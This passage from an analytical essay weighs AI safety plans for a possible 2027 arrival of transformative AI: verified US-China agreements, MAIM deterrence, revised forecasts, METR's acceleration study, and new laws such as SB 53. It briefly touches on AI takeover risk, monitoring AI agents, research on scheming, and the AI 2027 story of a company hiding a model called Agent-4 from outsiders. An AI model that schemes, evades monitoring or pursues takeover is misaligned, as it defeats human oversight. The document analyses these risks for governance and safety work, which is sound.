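A secret project is unlikely to evade the inspectors by using chips in ordinary phones and computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites the plan's estimate that such a project would have to link 5–10% of the world's devices to train one leading model. The largest successful training run spread across many places had been only about 0.1% the size of a leading one, and it used specialised AI chips.

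A much more efficient algorithm would be a bigger problem, because it might let a modest computer run a superintelligence. One reader wanted to ban researchers from sharing any discoveries, much as MIRI would for some subjects. Another pointed out that if the American and Chinese governments both knew of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret, so keeping it from everyone else would not protect the agreement. The team also objects that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Neither Plan A nor the MIRI draft offers a good solution if someone does find such an algorithm.

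Plan A might become more dangerous the longer it lasted. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that computing power and banned techniques would accumulate until, by the late 2030s, many companies and countries had them. Any of them could reach superintelligence within a week, so each would be tempted to move first in case another did. Agreements also break down. Astral Codex Ten mentions New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026.

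Under Plan A, both sides would destroy the new data centres if the deal fails, but leaders would have to carry out that threat quickly in a crisis. A reader of *AI 2040* preferred dismantling the factories and machines that make advanced chips, so that a new race could not begin for 10 to 20 years. Governments can count chips and factories, but the reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, since officials would struggle to tell a harmless improvement from a dangerous one.

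One of Plan A's defenders replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a hidden project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world full of monitored data centres, might win in a world with hardly any chips. The AI Futures Project has since listed limits on the number of chips among the alternatives it wants people to work out in detail, and says that limits on computing power would be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms. This weakens the case for the particular deal in the story, but not the case for having a deal.

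### The cost of delay

Delaying AI also delays any benefits it could bring. Astral Codex Ten warns that nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might happen while the world waits for an AI that could have prevented it, and concludes that a delay should last decades at most. Announcing the deal might also crash the stock market, since investors couldn't be sure when development would resume.

Kokotajlo answers that the slowdown would hardly feel slow. In the story, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs, while a "citizens' dividend" supports everyone else. But the team acknowledges that mainstream economists expect growth to continue at about 3% a year. If the economists are right, Plan A would not produce the wealth that is supposed to make the slowdown tolerable.

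The deal also makes sense only if superintelligence is near. Mowshowitz thinks it is, but says that anyone who disagrees should absolutely not want Plan A. If the forecast is wrong, halting the most advanced work in two countries and moving most of their AI chips would be a very expensive mistake. A wrong forecast would matter less for most of Hobbhahn's measures, because monitoring a model is useful and fairly cheap whenever powerful AI arrives.

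### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a third route in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They argue that a state will sabotage any rival that seems close to controlling superintelligence, first by hacking its project and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Since every state knows this, none can expect to win the race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Governments could make it more stable by building data centres away from cities and making clear in advance what would provoke an attack.

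MAIM doesn't need a signed agreement, which is a great advantage if the United States and China can't reach one. Katzke and Futerman saw the threat of attacks on data centres as a reason not to race, while under MAIM, governments would use that threat to keep the peace. But it would be hard to know when to attack, because an intelligence explosion could begin inside existing data centres and look much the same from outside. A state might attack too late, or attack a harmless project and start a war.

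Inspections would help with this, so MAIM would work better with some of the cooperation it is meant to do without. Hendrycks pointed out in the discussion of *AI 2040* that a third of what his team wrote about MAIM concerns verification. He also complained that Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction was a version of MAIM and that the plan should have cited it. The AI Futures Project called this an oversight and promised a footnote. One useful difference is that under Plan A both countries would have agreed beforehand which data centres to leave exposed.

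## How much to stake on 2027

How much effort a planner should stake on 2027 depends both on how likely AI is to take over AI research around then and on how much good the planner's work would do. Someone who gives 2027 only a one-in-five chance may still be right to work mainly on preparing for it, if that work does enough good. A planner may also have a project that will do more good in 2035, even if they think 2027 is more likely than not.

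### What the forecasters expected, and when

Kokotajlo's median forecast was about 2027 when he and his co-authors began writing "AI 2027", Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By the time they published it, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was around 2031. One of the co-authors explained in the comments on Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that changing the date in a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. The others thought 2027 was plausible enough to keep.

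The group has since revised its dates several times, and it forecasts more than one milestone. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher is more capable, and a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
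|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Newspapers took the January dates as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that autonomous coding had slipped to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. Kokotajlo wrote that the team's timelines were now a bit longer than at publication. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the speed in their story. At that pace, the explosive progress they had set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Jurkovic moved his median for AGI to the end of 2029 that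 month, because AI had sped up research less than he expected and had also spread less through the economy.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again in April. The team relied heavily on "time horizons", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Based on measurements, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long these take to double from five and a half months to four. He had also assumed that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years. He cut this to one year, a judgement based on what he had seen one model, Claude Opus 4.6, do.

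*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method that readers can check by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their speed without it. He thought this gain doubled every five months and that an Automated Coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 19. For the gain to grow from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, which gives a date of around May 2028.

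The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because researchers he respects thought progress was slower. Two other methods, which extrapolate from company revenue and from time horizons, gave dates similar to his. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and admit they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

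Since August the team has also made clear that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, without governments or companies slowing it down. This makes them suitable for people deciding whether to act, but a poor guide to what will happen if someone does.

### The November evidence

The largest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic examining unpublished data. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

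Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, which put it five months ahead of "AI 2027". Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance of an AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

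This is a big change from August, three months earlier, when AI's help with AI research was one of the measures on which reality lagged well behind the story. Either research sped up suddenly or at least one of the two estimates is badly off. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations put the researcher's arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028.

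Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, finds the result alarming because, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). A constant doubling of speed would bring future progress forward, but if the speed-up kept growing, that progress would be compressed into months.

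There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on METR's estimate. It covers one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports. A true figure of 1.3 would hardly be surprising, since the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

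AI's performance on easily checked tasks may be a bad guide to how well it can do the rest of a researcher's job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from inside OpenAI on the tasks its staff give to AI. The length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than "AI 2027" or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict, and he thinks the gap is widening. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated a smaller gap, with time horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies two or three times shorter than on METR's tests and no sign that the difference was growing quickly. On tasks that are easy to check, it estimated that time horizons were about 20 times longer.

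Naam and METR could both be right, since they looked at different companies and different kinds of work. If they are, the arrival date of transformative AI depends on how much of AI research consists of tasks a computer can score, and how much needs judgement about which experiments are worth running.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave much later dates in April and May 2026. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, in 2047. But the panel defined AGI as an AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could take over AI research well before it reached that standard. The panel also answered before METR's study, and the Institute thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating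 progress.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. That estimate seems reasonable given the evidence, and so does a somewhat lower one. An estimate below 10%, the level at which Hobbhahn thought a plan became necessary, now seems hard to justify.

### Probability times leverage

Mia Taylor and William MacAskill offer a rule for using the probability of an arrival date to decide what to prepare for in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The value of preparing for a date is its probability multiplied by the leverage of the work, meaning how much good the work does if transformative AI arrives then.

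Suppose the chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027 is 20%. Work that helps only in that case has an expected value of 0.2*S*, where *S* is how much the work would help if AI did arrive by then. Work that helps only if AI arrives later has an expected value of 0.8*L*, where *L* is how much it would help in that case. Preparing for 2027 is better only if *S* is more than four times *L*. If the chance is 10%, *S* has to be more than nine times *L*, and if it is 40%, more than one and a half times.

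People often argue that *S* is much larger because few people are preparing for a very early arrival, and because an early arrival is more dangerous, so there is more risk to remove. Taylor and MacAskill add that if AI arrived later, governments and other institutions would have longer to notice the problem and might solve more of it without help. Safety researchers also have more influence now, because many of them work at or with the leading companies. They would probably have less influence in a government project, and less still if China took the lead.

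If transformative AI arrives later, people will have more time to train researchers, build organisations and understand the problem better. The effective altruism community, to which many people in the field belong, has grown by 10–25% a year. Another eight years at that rate would make it two to six times as large. With a later arrival, progress would probably also be slower once AI took over the research, giving people more warning and more time to use AI systems they could still control.

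Taylor and MacAskill think most discussions leave out how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover. By their rough estimates, that future would be 29% better (Taylor) or 54% better (MacAskill) if AI research became fully automated by 2035 instead of 2027. A sudden arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Their estimates are lower for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments would be more likely to lead.

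This means that if the remaining 80% of the probability all fell around 2035, work for 2027 would, to be equally valuable, have to reduce takeover risk by about five to six times as many percentage points as work for 2035. However, Taylor and MacAskill say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day, so these figures aren't a sound basis for choosing a career.

Their practical advice depends more on who is deciding, so people who agree on the forecast may still be right to prepare for different dates. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on short timelines. Funders should look closer to 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well when there is no time to train anyone. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, should look towards 2045, because their work is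 wasted if AI takes over first, and a takeover seems less likely on a longer timeline.

The calculation also changes if work aimed at one date is useful at another. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, who gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years, argued that work aimed at short timelines usually transfers well to longer ones, while the reverse is less true. If work aimed at 2027 would do half as much good later as work designed for a later date, then at a 20% chance of 2027 it needs twice the leverage of the later work to be equally worthwhile, instead of four times.

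Ord, a philosopher who has written a book on existential risk, worries that people in AI safety may already be betting too heavily on an early date. Writing before METR's study, he gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI and about a one-in-five chance that it would arrive within five years, roughly the time a book needs to have an effect. A book would therefore keep about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. New research fields and organisations can also grow for decades, so a few successes may outweigh many projects that come too late.

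He adds that people can lose credibility when a date they predicted turns out to be wrong. Many media outlets reported "AI 2027" as a firm prediction, and he expects some people to dismiss its authors, and perhaps the wider field, if transformative AI doesn't arrive that year. One reader thought they should have chosen 2029 or 2030 for this reason. Another replied that someone who sees a serious danger should warn people that it could come early, even if that is less likely than not. The second view seems right for a warning, but an author who takes it has to state the odds very clearly.

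### Handing over unfinished research

Vladimir Nesov, in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), questions whether slow research is any less valuable if AI arrives early. He argues that AI systems that take over alignment research will need directions, and that people can give them a half-finished theory to complete. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. He has in mind subjects such as decision theory, which human researchers might not turn into practical methods for decades.

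Jurkovic replied that AI researchers will pursue a theory only if the company's leaders, or AI systems they defer to, think it worthwhile. People working on neglected theories would therefore need to win the companies' respect first. Another researcher thought outsiders could use the models that companies sell to the public, but companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research.

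Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, thought short timelines would make this research about ten times less useful. Time spent on theory is taken from monitoring, interpretability or policy, and a mistaken theory might mislead the AI systems that later work from it. He also suspected that theorists liked the argument because it gave them a reason to continue their work.

This disagreement over whether AI systems can be trusted to finish the work matters more to a theorist's choice the likelier transformative AI is to arrive in 2027. If the chance is 20%, and Nesov is entirely right that long-term research would keep its full value in that case, work useful only in 2027 needs five times the leverage of the research to be worth as much. If the research would keep only a tenth of its value, the figure is 4.1, so the choice is nearly the same. At 60%, the figures are 1.7 and just under 0.8, so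 the disagreement can change the choice.

### Measures that don't depend on the date

Forecasts have recently changed faster than most projects can adapt. Lifland's median forecast for an Automated Coder moved earlier by about a year and a half between January and April 2026, and his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved earlier by about three years between August and November. A researcher who abandoned a two-year project each time the forecast changed would finish very little, and would often switch to a quicker but worse project.

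Uncertainty about the date favours measures that are useful whenever powerful AI arrives, such as monitoring AI agents, protecting whistleblowers and tracking chips. Campaigners for a pause make a similar claim for their proposal, since the case for stopping until developers can show that continuing is safe doesn't rest on a particular year. They are right about the principle, but the drawbacks of a pause depend a great deal on how long it has to last.

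Other measures are good only if the early date is right. Ord warns against compromising one's values to please the current leaders of companies and governments, because different people may be in charge by 2035. Spending all of one's savings or skipping necessary training would also be hard to undo. These choices need a high probability of early arrival, or very high leverage, to justify them.

A plan for 2027 can be worth writing even if transformative AI probably won't arrive that early. People would have to use it largely as written, whereas they can correct a bad plan for 2035 in 2030, after they have seen how more capable systems behave. Ord compares a government that ignores the early date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Even at 10%, it would be worth having someone plan the evacuation. Writing an AI safety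 plan takes a few people's time, while carrying it out may cost billions, so a low probability can justify writing the plan without justifying all of that spending.

Mowshowitz thinks a good plan must work if the crucial events happen in 2027 and have a fallback if they don't. He had not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

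## Treaties, laws and new institutions: what was left out and whether the reasons held

Most authors who planned for 2027 left out measures that depend on parliaments, diplomats and new agencies, while supporters of a verified agreement based their plans on them. In the table, "central" means the plan relies on the measure, "deferred" means the author postpones it or ranks it behind others, and "assumed" means the author counts on it without planning for it. "AI 2027" is a forecast, so its column records what happens in its better ending.

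| Measure | "Situational Awareness" | Hobbhahn | "AI 2027" (slowdown) | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Deferred | Absent | Deferred | Central | Central |
| Domestic law | Absent | Absent | Absent | Central | Central |
| Outside audit | Absent | Assumed | Absent | Central | Central |
| Public persuasion | Assumed | Deferred | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Fundamental research | Deferred | Deferred | Absent | Deferred | Assumed |
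| Company monitoring | Deferred | Central | Central | Central | Absent |
| Security | Central | Central | Central | Central | Absent |
| AI-run alignment research | Central | Central | Central | Central | Absent |

Jurkovic shares Hobbhahn's emphasis on work inside the companies, but he expects the American government to take close control of them in any case.

Nearly all of these works need somebody to be persuaded, but none makes public persuasion central. In *Situational Awareness*, a consensus forms by itself as trends turn into results and the first terrifying demonstrations of AI appear. The public outcry in "AI 2027" depends on a leak. Plan A starts with a wise president. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the If Anyone Builds It website and resembles MIRI's draft treaty, is for governments that have already recognised the danger. Hobbhahn comes closest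 to proposing a method. He wants researchers to build demonstrations that politicians and their voters can understand, because these can make a seemingly distant problem feel urgent.

His "absent" rating for treaties also needs a qualification. *What's the short timeline plan?* rules out major treaties, but it lists "sufficiently good international AI governance" among the further things he would like to be true and does not discuss. He apparently thinks the world needs some form of this and leaves it to others.

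### Three premises

None of these authors sets out the case against slow measures in full. Put together, their reasons come to three premises:

1. The measure takes longer than the time left.
2. A measure that is unfinished at the deadline is worth nothing.
3. Effort spent on it comes out of faster measures.

If the first two are true, the slow measure achieves nothing, and if the third is also true, it does harm. If the third is false, a planner could pursue slow measures without losing anything, in case the early date turned out to be wrong.

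Aschenbrenner relies mainly on the first premise. He pictures regulators spending a few years on careful evaluations and then pushing standards through a bureaucracy, while the situation in an intelligence explosion changes every week. Hobbhahn reasons similarly about fundamental research, which he calls too risky a bet if only two or three years remain. Jurkovic's rule that work can be left to AGI if it doesn't need to be done beforehand assumes something like the second premise.

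### How fast governments can move

Aschenbrenner himself gives good evidence against the first premise. In *Situational Awareness* he recalls late February 2020, when he was sure Covid was about to sweep the United States, while the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to see Broadway shows. Within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10% of GDP.

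He uses Covid to argue that the government will eventually take charge of AI. But Congress responded to Covid by passing laws. If frightened legislators could spend a tenth of national income within weeks, they could presumably also pass a licensing law for a handful of companies.

He also gives a slower example, the atomic bomb. Einstein warned President Roosevelt about it in a 1939 letter. The physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of research money, and an American committee ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable. The full-scale project began only in December 1941. In both cases the government did little while the danger seemed remote and then a great deal at once. It is therefore hard to put a fixed number on how long a measure needs, since most of that time may pass before anyone in power is worried.

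The Covid example is much weaker evidence about treaties, because Congress could send the money through existing agencies and needed no other country's consent. A treaty on AI needs two governments to be alarmed at the same time, and verifying compliance would also require equipment that nobody has finished building.

One commenter on Hobbhahn's post thought that once officials and the public were alarmed, the United States and China might agree on a treaty within "a year to weeks". The Limited Test Ban Treaty is a partial precedent. American, British and Soviet negotiators settled it in less than two weeks in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it came into force that October. But they had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s, and they finished quickly by leaving out underground tests, where they had disagreed about inspections. Plan A and MIRI's draft would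 both need inspectors on the other side's territory, which the 1963 treaty did not.

Governments can also undo emergency measures as quickly as they adopt them. Another commenter cited Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, which plausibly saved millions of lives but was dismantled by the government soon afterwards. A law passed in a panic over AI might also be undone once the panic ended, whereas Plan A has to last for more than a decade. Astral Codex Ten mentions the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

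### Counting back from the deadline

Whether a measure can be ready in time depends on when work on it starts. Suppose AGI arrives either at the end of 2027 or in mid-2030, Lifland's April 2026 median for an Automated Coder. Plan A's verification equipment would take one to two years to prepare. According to the notes in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, the START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent negotiation before it was signed in 1991. It came into force in 1994.

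| Measure | Time needed | Latest start for the end of 2027 | Latest start for mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification equipment, if all goes well | 1 year | End of 2026 | Mid-2029 |
| Verification equipment, with delays | 2 years | End of 2025 | Mid-2028 |
| A treaty negotiated in a crisis | Up to 1 year | End of 2026 | Mid-2029 |
| A treaty as slow as START, to signature | 9 years | End of 2018 | Mid-2021 |
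| A treaty as slow as START, to entry into force | About 12 years | End of 2015 | Mid-2018 |

A treaty that took as long to negotiate as START would come too late for either date, even if talks had begun the day Aschenbrenner published. So if START is the right comparison, the first premise is true of treaties.

When Hobbhahn wrote in January 2025, there was still time to get verification equipment ready before transformative AI arrived at the end of 2027. Even the two-year programme could have finished in January 2027, most of a year early. By late November 2026, the two-year programme was too late for that date, and the one-year version had to start within about a month. There was still plenty of time for either if the arrival was in mid-2030. A planner in early 2025 who dropped everything to do with treaties because treaties are slow would therefore also have dropped verification equipment,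 which could have been ready in time.

The treaty would take time to carry out after it came into force. The draft on If Anyone Builds It gives countries 120 days to find their larger groups of AI chips and move them to monitored sites. To finish this by the end of 2027, the treaty would have to be in force by about the start of September. It would also have to create its own inspectorate, because AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed for more than a decade when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it the job of inspections.

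The plans don't require an agreement to be in place before AGI arrives. Aschenbrenner expects AGI by the end of 2027 and superintelligence in 2030, so on his dates an agreement in 2028 could still prevent the most dangerous systems. But countries would then be negotiating during an intelligence explosion, which is when Kokotajlo's team worries most about secret projects. That is a reason to start early, but it doesn't make a late agreement useless.

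Treaties also have a deadline that doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Chips and algorithms improve every year, and Astral Codex Ten points out that once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university's computers, a government could no longer be sure that nobody was hiding a few such computers. Some commenters on *What's the short timeline plan?* thought this was a better reason than lack of time for leaving governments out. One considered improvements in algorithms mostly impossible to control, and AI governance "basically worthless" if those improvements determine who has powerful AI. He would work on alignment and defences against biological attack instead. Another was about 80% confident that the world is like this, but refused to give up on that scenario and wanted plans made for it.

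Commenters in the thread cite as evidence an open model that cost $450 to train. That figure covers only further training of an existing model, which cost far more to make. It does show that limits on training have to cover the cheap last stages too, as MIRI's draft does with a separate, lower ceiling. If the commenters are right, a treaty is hopeless whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2035. But waiting makes an agreement harder to verify if they are only partly right and chips still matter for a few more years.

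### What unfinished work is worth

The second premise is true of some measures. Neither country can learn much about what the other is hiding from a list of half the world's AI chips, and an unratified treaty binds nobody. But much of the work that leads up to a treaty is still useful if the treaty comes late. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School, argues that near-term research and policy work can make later agreements more likely by lowering the cost of verifying them and easing governments' worries about security. A device that can show what a chip is doing without revealing a company's secrets would be as useful to negotiators in 2029 as in 2027.

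Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, in 1957, before there was a Non-Proliferation Treaty to enforce. When the treaty took effect in 1970, a working inspectorate already existed. Anyone who had judged the agency in 1960 by whether it had stopped the spread of nuclear weapons would have called it a failure.

Drafts can also be useful before anyone adopts them. Astral Codex Ten justifies Plan A with Milton Friedman's remark that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what follows. After a shock like Covid there would be only weeks to act, so someone has to write the plan in the years before, when doing so looks like a waste of time.

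The treaty's supporters disagree about half-measures. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* says governments might prefer smaller steps that leave AI research running and keep open the option of stopping it later. It advises against this, arguing that matters are already out of hand and that the danger probably won't become much clearer before it is too late. MIRI's technical governance team is nevertheless working on such steps. The paper may be right that small steps won't be enough, but a government that has never counted its chips cannot carry out the treaty either, so the small steps have to come first.

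### Where the effort comes from

The third premise assumes that a planner can move effort freely from one kind of work to another, but most effort can't be moved this way. An engineer who builds monitors for AI agents would probably make a poor arms-control negotiator, and few diplomats could train a probe. The different kinds of work compete mainly for money and the attention of a small number of senior people. Astral Codex Ten's writer, for instance, mentions recommending grants to organisations developing verification equipment, and the same donors could have funded research on scheming.

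Work with governments can also help the faster measures. Hobbhahn counts on the American government to protect the AGI project, and officials are unlikely to do this well if they have never heard the argument for it. Another commenter on his post added that AGI would cause economic and military tension between countries, and that any good solution would have to involve governments. That tension could remain even if a company carried out every measure in Hobbhahn's first layer.

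The measures also conflict in their aims, which is a more serious problem than the time they take. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information through verification, since any inspector admitted to a data centre might carry some out. Aschenbrenner's plan depends above all on security and a long lead, and a treaty would damage both. That is a better argument for his position than the shortage of time, but it rests on his view that winning the race is safer than stopping it.

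### The laws that passed

What governments did in 2025 and 2026 gives a rough test of how slow they are.

| Act | Agreed | Binding? | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Yes | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Yes | 1 January 2027 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Adopted 2024 | Yes | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
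| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | No | No legal force |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Announced September 2026 | No | First session held in September 2026 |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Reached November 2026 | No, and unwritten | No date given |

Hobbhahn assumed that no big law would come, and he had good reason to expect little from American legislators. On 29 September 2024, three months before his post, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Exactly a year later Newsom signed a less strict successor, SB 53. Companies had to comply with it from 1 January 2026, about a year after Hobbhahn's post.

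California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of any risk assessments of models they use internally. The law protects employees who work on such risks from punishment for reporting a serious danger. The summaries and the employee protections address problems described in "AI 2027", where OpenBrain hides Agent-4 from outsiders and sidelines potential whistleblowers.

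But SB 53 leaves the decision with the company, and nothing in it would have made OpenBrain stop using Agent-4. The highest penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties. Hobbhahn did think governments might make some voluntary commitments compulsory, and SB 53 does this for the safety frameworks that the leading companies had already published.

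New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, which is shorter than California's. The act takes effect at the start of 2027, about a year and a half after the legislature's vote. That is the year in which AI is forecast to take over AI research in three of the four main works.

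The European Union has stronger powers and took much longer to acquire them. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and legislators later added rules for general-purpose models, the kind that ChatGPT runs on. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, test a model, require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to models that companies put on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

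The European law took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement. Nobody who began such a law in January 2025 could have expected it to be working by the end of 2027. Europe has these powers in time for an arrival in 2027 only because its officials started 19 months before ChatGPT came out, for reasons that had little to do with AGI. This supports the first premise for anyone who begins late, but it also supports starting slow measures before they become urgent.

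### The accord and the talks with China

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord goes further than SB 53 by including an outside auditor, but it is voluntary, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking any law.

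The talks with China began in the same month. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries were discussing guardrails while Trump publicly rejected them. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

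The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their officials were preparing a separate session. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed this session for 27 November, after a first one led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The confirmed date is some evidence that the talks are becoming regular, but it doesn't show that the second session took place or produced a result.

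Bessent described the agenda in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep human judgement in command, and alert each other directly to serious incidents. These sensible subjects come close to the early stages of MIRI's timetable, but the agenda he described did not include chip tracking or advance notice of large training runs.

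The Shenzhen meeting produced one substantive agreement. Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They have not decided which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough.

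Trump said that he and Xi thought at least minimal safeguards were good. When reporters asked what "minimal" meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, as the Czech site iDNES.cz reported in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

The subject the two countries chose is also among the hardest to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* identifies AI in mobile devices such as weapons as an area where detailed rules face severe political obstacles. A data centre is easier to inspect because it is large and stays where it is, but no inspector can see whether an officer really considered a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. The two countries understandably began with the promise that was easiest to make, but it gives them no practice in the kind of checking a treaty on superintelligence would need.

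Meanwhile, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told an interviewer that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own. He said it was probably many years behind. If China does succeed in building its own, inspectors looking for its chips would have to rely more on Chinese factory records and less on Nvidia's sales figures. The controls help preserve the lead that Aschenbrenner cares about, but they may make Plan A's inventory of chips harder to compile.

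### Were the authors right to leave governments out?

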